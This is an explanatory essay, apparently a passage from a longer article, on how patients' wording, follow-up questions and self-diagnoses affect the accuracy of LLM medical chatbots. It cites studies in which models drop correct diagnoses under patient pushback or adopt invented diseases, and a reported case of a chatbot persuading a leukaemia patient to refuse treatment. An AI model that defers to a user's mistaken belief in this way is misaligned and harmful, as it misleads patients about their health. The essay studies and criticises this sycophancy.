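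People may also tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. *Patients do not behave the same way with an AI* describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote reports of headaches or flu-like symptoms, believing that either a chatbot or a doctor would read them. Reports for the chatbot averaged 228.7 characters, about 11% shorter than the 255.6 for the doctor, and were less useful for medical assessment. That difference in length is too small to explain much of the loss in the Oxford trial.

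### Follow-up questions

A normaliser could change the gallstone patient's "stomach pain" to "abdominal pain", but it could not determine whether the pain was under the ribs on the right. A rewriting model that added that detail would be inventing a symptom, as rewriters sometimes do. The detail has to come from the patient, and doctors usually ask for it. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* found that doctors' first replies to patients were often a series of questions, whereas chatbots often listed possible explanations and only occasionally asked for more detail.

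In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested the value of asking real patients questions. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these based their questions on the standard ones doctors learn, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse, and the other two chose their own.

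The researchers compared the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses with those participants reported receiving from a clinician. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-guided one. Accuracy was 77.5% with standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from a fixed list of questions.

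This is stronger evidence than a test with simulated patients, although it relies on self-reported diagnoses. It also measures the chatbot's list, not what people concluded from it. Follow-up questions may recover much of what patients leave out, but the Oxford participants also overlooked correct suggestions, and better questions might not change that.

In *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had eleven models interview simulated patients covering 26 diseases. When the interviews grew from five questions to nine, the models collected more relevant history but did not diagnose more accurately. A model that fixed on a loosely related keyword could spend several questions on it and become more likely to reach the wrong diagnosis. Over-focus can therefore also determine which symptoms a patient gets the chance to mention.

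The format of the questions can introduce errors too. Seo and colleagues offered the patient a list of options after each question and counted every unselected option as a symptom the patient did not have. Someone with a tight chest who ticked only "shortness of breath" would appear to have denied cold sweats, dizziness and nausea. Real patients may be careless with such lists. In *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, an interview study in Sweden, a health professional said that some patients do not properly answer questions that seem irrelevant.

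A chatbot can also collect the history and leave the diagnosis to a doctor. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a trial of such a system, PreA, with 2,069 patients in China. Patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, and the consultation that followed took 3.14 minutes on average, compared with 4.41 without the chatbot. Patients also found it easier to communicate with the specialist. These results do not show whether the diagnosis was right.

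### Patients who name a disease

Patients may also mislead a model by telling it what they think they have. In *Language models are susceptible to incorrect patient self-diagnosis in medical applications*, Ziaei and Schmidgall (2023) added a sentence to each of 400 MedQA questions saying that the patient "is convinced that various medical sources suggest" a particular wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 53% to 37% for GPT-3.5, from 45% to 26% for Google's PaLM and from 36% to 26% for Llama 2 70B, but only from 75% to 73% for GPT-4.

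Schmidgall and colleagues included the same sentence in their 2024 test of seven misleading cues. Warning the models about the bias being tested improved average accuracy by 3.5% to 6.5% in five of the six models, but did not fully restore it. In both tests, the model gave a single answer and the patient never replied, so the tests resembled exam questions with a misleading hint more than a consultation.

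In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (October 2026), Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues examined how models respond when a patient keeps arguing. They rewrote 1,391 cases from MedQA and another diagnosis test in the first person and gave them to nine models. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses. A separate model, playing the patient, then replied three times without adding any symptom or test result, and the diagnosing model updated its list after each reply.

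The researchers varied how accurate the patient's belief was. It could be the correct diagnosis, a plausible wrong answer from the original question, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ, or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome". They also varied how the patient argued. One character had read health forums all night, one could not accept a frightening diagnosis, one had consulted other chatbots, and one claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing. Each character raised the belief in the first reply, defended it in the second and usually cited outside support in the third.

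Two more characters served as controls. The neutral patient accepted the diagnosis and asked only practical questions, which showed how much a model's list changes when the patient doesn't challenge it. The doubtful patient asked things like "Are you sure?" but never named a disease. The table shows how often the leading diagnosis had changed after three replies.

| Model | Neutral patient | Doubtful patient | Plausible wrong disease | Invented disease |
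|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.9% | 48.4% | 29.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.2% | 63.3% | 41.5% | 24.0% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 4.7% | 40.5% | 48.3% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.2% | 91.5% | 79.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% | 78.6% | 65.2% | 31.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 76.4% | 59.5% | 60.4% |

Overall, the nine models changed their leading diagnosis to the one the patient wrongly believed in 23.2% of conversations, and to some other diagnosis in a further 19.5%. The patient who claimed a rare disease was the most persuasive, and 43.0% of that patient's conversations ended in agreement. Most changes came after the patient's first reply.

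GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 24.0% of conversations about an invented disease, but it did so almost as often (20.2%) in the neutral control, where nobody challenged it. It adopted the invented disease itself in only 2.8% of the conversations about one, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Mistral was too unstable for its results to show much about the influence of patients.

For every model in the table except MedGemma, a patient's vague doubt changed the diagnosis more often than a patient's suggestion of a plausible but wrong disease. Much of the effect therefore comes from models changing the diagnosis in response to disagreement, rather than from over-focus on the disease the patient suggests. The new diagnosis may be no better supported.

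Gemma's results show over-focus on the patient's suggestion most clearly. In one case, a 60-year-old glass worker had silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling silica dust, and Gemma ranked it first with a confidence of 5 out of 5. The patient replied that silicosis would destroy his life and asked whether he might have "Vorliera syndrome", which does not exist. Gemma immediately ranked Vorliera syndrome first, followed by the name of a real lung disease in brackets, and by the next reply had cut its confidence in silicosis to 2.

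These changes made the diagnoses worse. When the patient suggested a plausible but wrong disease, accuracy on the MedQA cases fell by between 11.3 percentage points (Qwen3.5 9B) and 31.9 points (Gemma). Claude's fell from 60.3% to 48.9%. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were the models in the free versions of their chatbots at the time, not the strongest models. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in every model that allowed it, so a paying user might see better results.

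### Biased accounts and attempted remedies

A patient who suspects a disease may also emphasise the symptoms that fit it. Zuo, Wan and Wang simulated this in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, June 2026), using GPT-4o mini to play the patient in 1,273 MedQA cases. In the biased version, the simulated patient believed a wrong answer, stressed the findings that supported it and played down the others without leaving them out. Six models each held three rounds of conversation with the patient and then chose from the four answer options.

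Accuracy was 7.0 to 39.0 points lower than with an unbiased patient. If the errors had been random, a third of them would have matched the patient's belief, since each question has three wrong options. The actual share ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for GPT-3.5.

Instructions helped only a little. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy with biased patients by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling them to look out for the patient's bias changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +7.8 points, and asking them to separate objective from subjective information made four of the six models less accurate. Reducing the randomness of the models' answers did not reliably help either.

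The researchers then let each model conduct the interview but passed the transcript to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for the diagnosis.

| Interviewing model | Its own diagnosis, unbiased patient | Its own diagnosis, biased patient | o1-mini's diagnosis, unbiased patient | o1-mini's diagnosis, biased patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 85.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% |
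| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.0% | 25.0% | 78.5% | 63.7% |

Zuo and colleagues conclude that separating conversation from diagnosis makes a system more resistant to bias, but their figures suggest that the gain came from using a stronger model for the diagnosis. When o1-mini did both jobs, it scored 87.2% with unbiased patients and 85.1% with biased ones, better than any of the divided systems. Dividing the work therefore seems to have reduced the gain. One likely reason is that the transcript included the interviewing model's replies, which may already have agreed with the patient. With GPT-4o as interviewer, dividing the work increased the drop in score caused by bias from 8.5 to 12.4 points.

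Developers can also train a system to withstand specific kinds of pressure. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a triage chatbot for use in South Africa and a simulated pregnant woman who has bleeding at 18 weeks. She plays it down in six ways, for example by saying that she will see her midwife on Thursday or that spotting is common. After revision, the chatbot still advised urgent care every time. This example covers one symptom in a simulated conversation, and Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more than human participants did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

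### Why synonym mapping leaves the suggestion in place

None of these experiments mapped the patient's words to standard terms first, but mapping would probably not remove a patient's misleading self-diagnosis. If a patient writes "I'm sure this is lupus", the disease name is already a valid medical term, like "sarcoidosis" in the story tests, so it would still reach the model.

Mapping could turn a patient's worry into an apparent diagnosis. Suppose a patient with a cough writes "I keep thinking it's the big C". A normaliser might correctly link "the big C" to the concept for cancer. If the software stores the code without recording that the patient only fears cancer, the model receives "cough, cancer" and may treat the cancer as part of the medical history. A separate field for the patient's concerns would prevent this, provided the diagnosing model treats that field differently from the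 findings.

A normaliser could, however, help with invented diseases. Manoranjan and colleagues made sure that their invented names did not closely match any UMLS concept, so a system could flag "Vorliera syndrome" as unknown and ask the patient about it. An embedding search would need a minimum similarity score, or it would return a real disease.

Removing the disease name from the message would not remove all the influence of the patient's belief. In Zuo and colleagues' simulation, that belief also affected which symptoms were emphasised, and those symptoms would remain without the name.

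### When a patient's suspicion is good evidence

Ignoring patients' suspicions altogether would be a mistake, because patients know things that a model does not. They may recognise a disease that runs in the family or a problem they have had before. Bayes' rule can treat a suspicion as another finding. In an invented example, a disease affects 2% of patients with a certain set of symptoms. Of those who have it, 40% suspect it, and of those who do not, 5% suspect it. For a patient who suspects the disease, the probability is:

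(0.02 × 0.4) / (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.14

The suspicion raises the probability from 2% to 14%. That could justify a test, but the disease should not become the leading diagnosis. Repeating the suspicion adds no evidence. A model that counted it as new evidence in each of three replies would multiply the odds by eight each time and reach a probability of 91%.

Manoranjan and colleagues were looking for roughly this error. Their patients suggested a disease but added no clinical information, so a model could reasonably move that disease up its list but had little reason to put it first. There is more reason to listen to patients when their suggestion is plausible than when it is unrelated to their symptoms, and a patient's suspicion cannot justify diagnosing a disease that does not exist.

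The researchers also tested the models with patients who suggested the correct diagnosis. Every model except Mistral adopted correct beliefs more often than wrong ones, so most models take some account of whether a suggestion fits the case. But Gemma adopted correct beliefs only 1.4 points more often than plausible wrong ones. When the patient named the right disease, Llama 3.1 8B moved from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 51.9% of conversations, though it accepted plausible wrong diseases almost as readily.

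Claude made that correction in only 6.7% of conversations, partly because it had fewer mistakes to correct. It also abandoned a quarter of its correct diagnoses, even though the patient was naming the same disease. This may be due to a flaw in the test, since some simulated patients were instructed to argue against the model's diagnosis even when it matched their own.

Real cases show that patients' own diagnoses can help or harm them. The man with familial Mediterranean fever found his diagnosis by pursuing a possibility that doctors had missed for decades. Manoranjan and colleagues describe Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, whose chatbot persuaded him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his doctor recommended would make it worse. He refused the treatment until it was too late, and died of his cancer.

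When a patient suspects a particular disease, a model can often judge how much weight to give the suspicion by asking what it is based on. "My sister has it" is family history, and "it feels the same as last time" may reveal an earlier illness, so both add new evidence. "I read about it online" adds very little, even if the patient repeats it.
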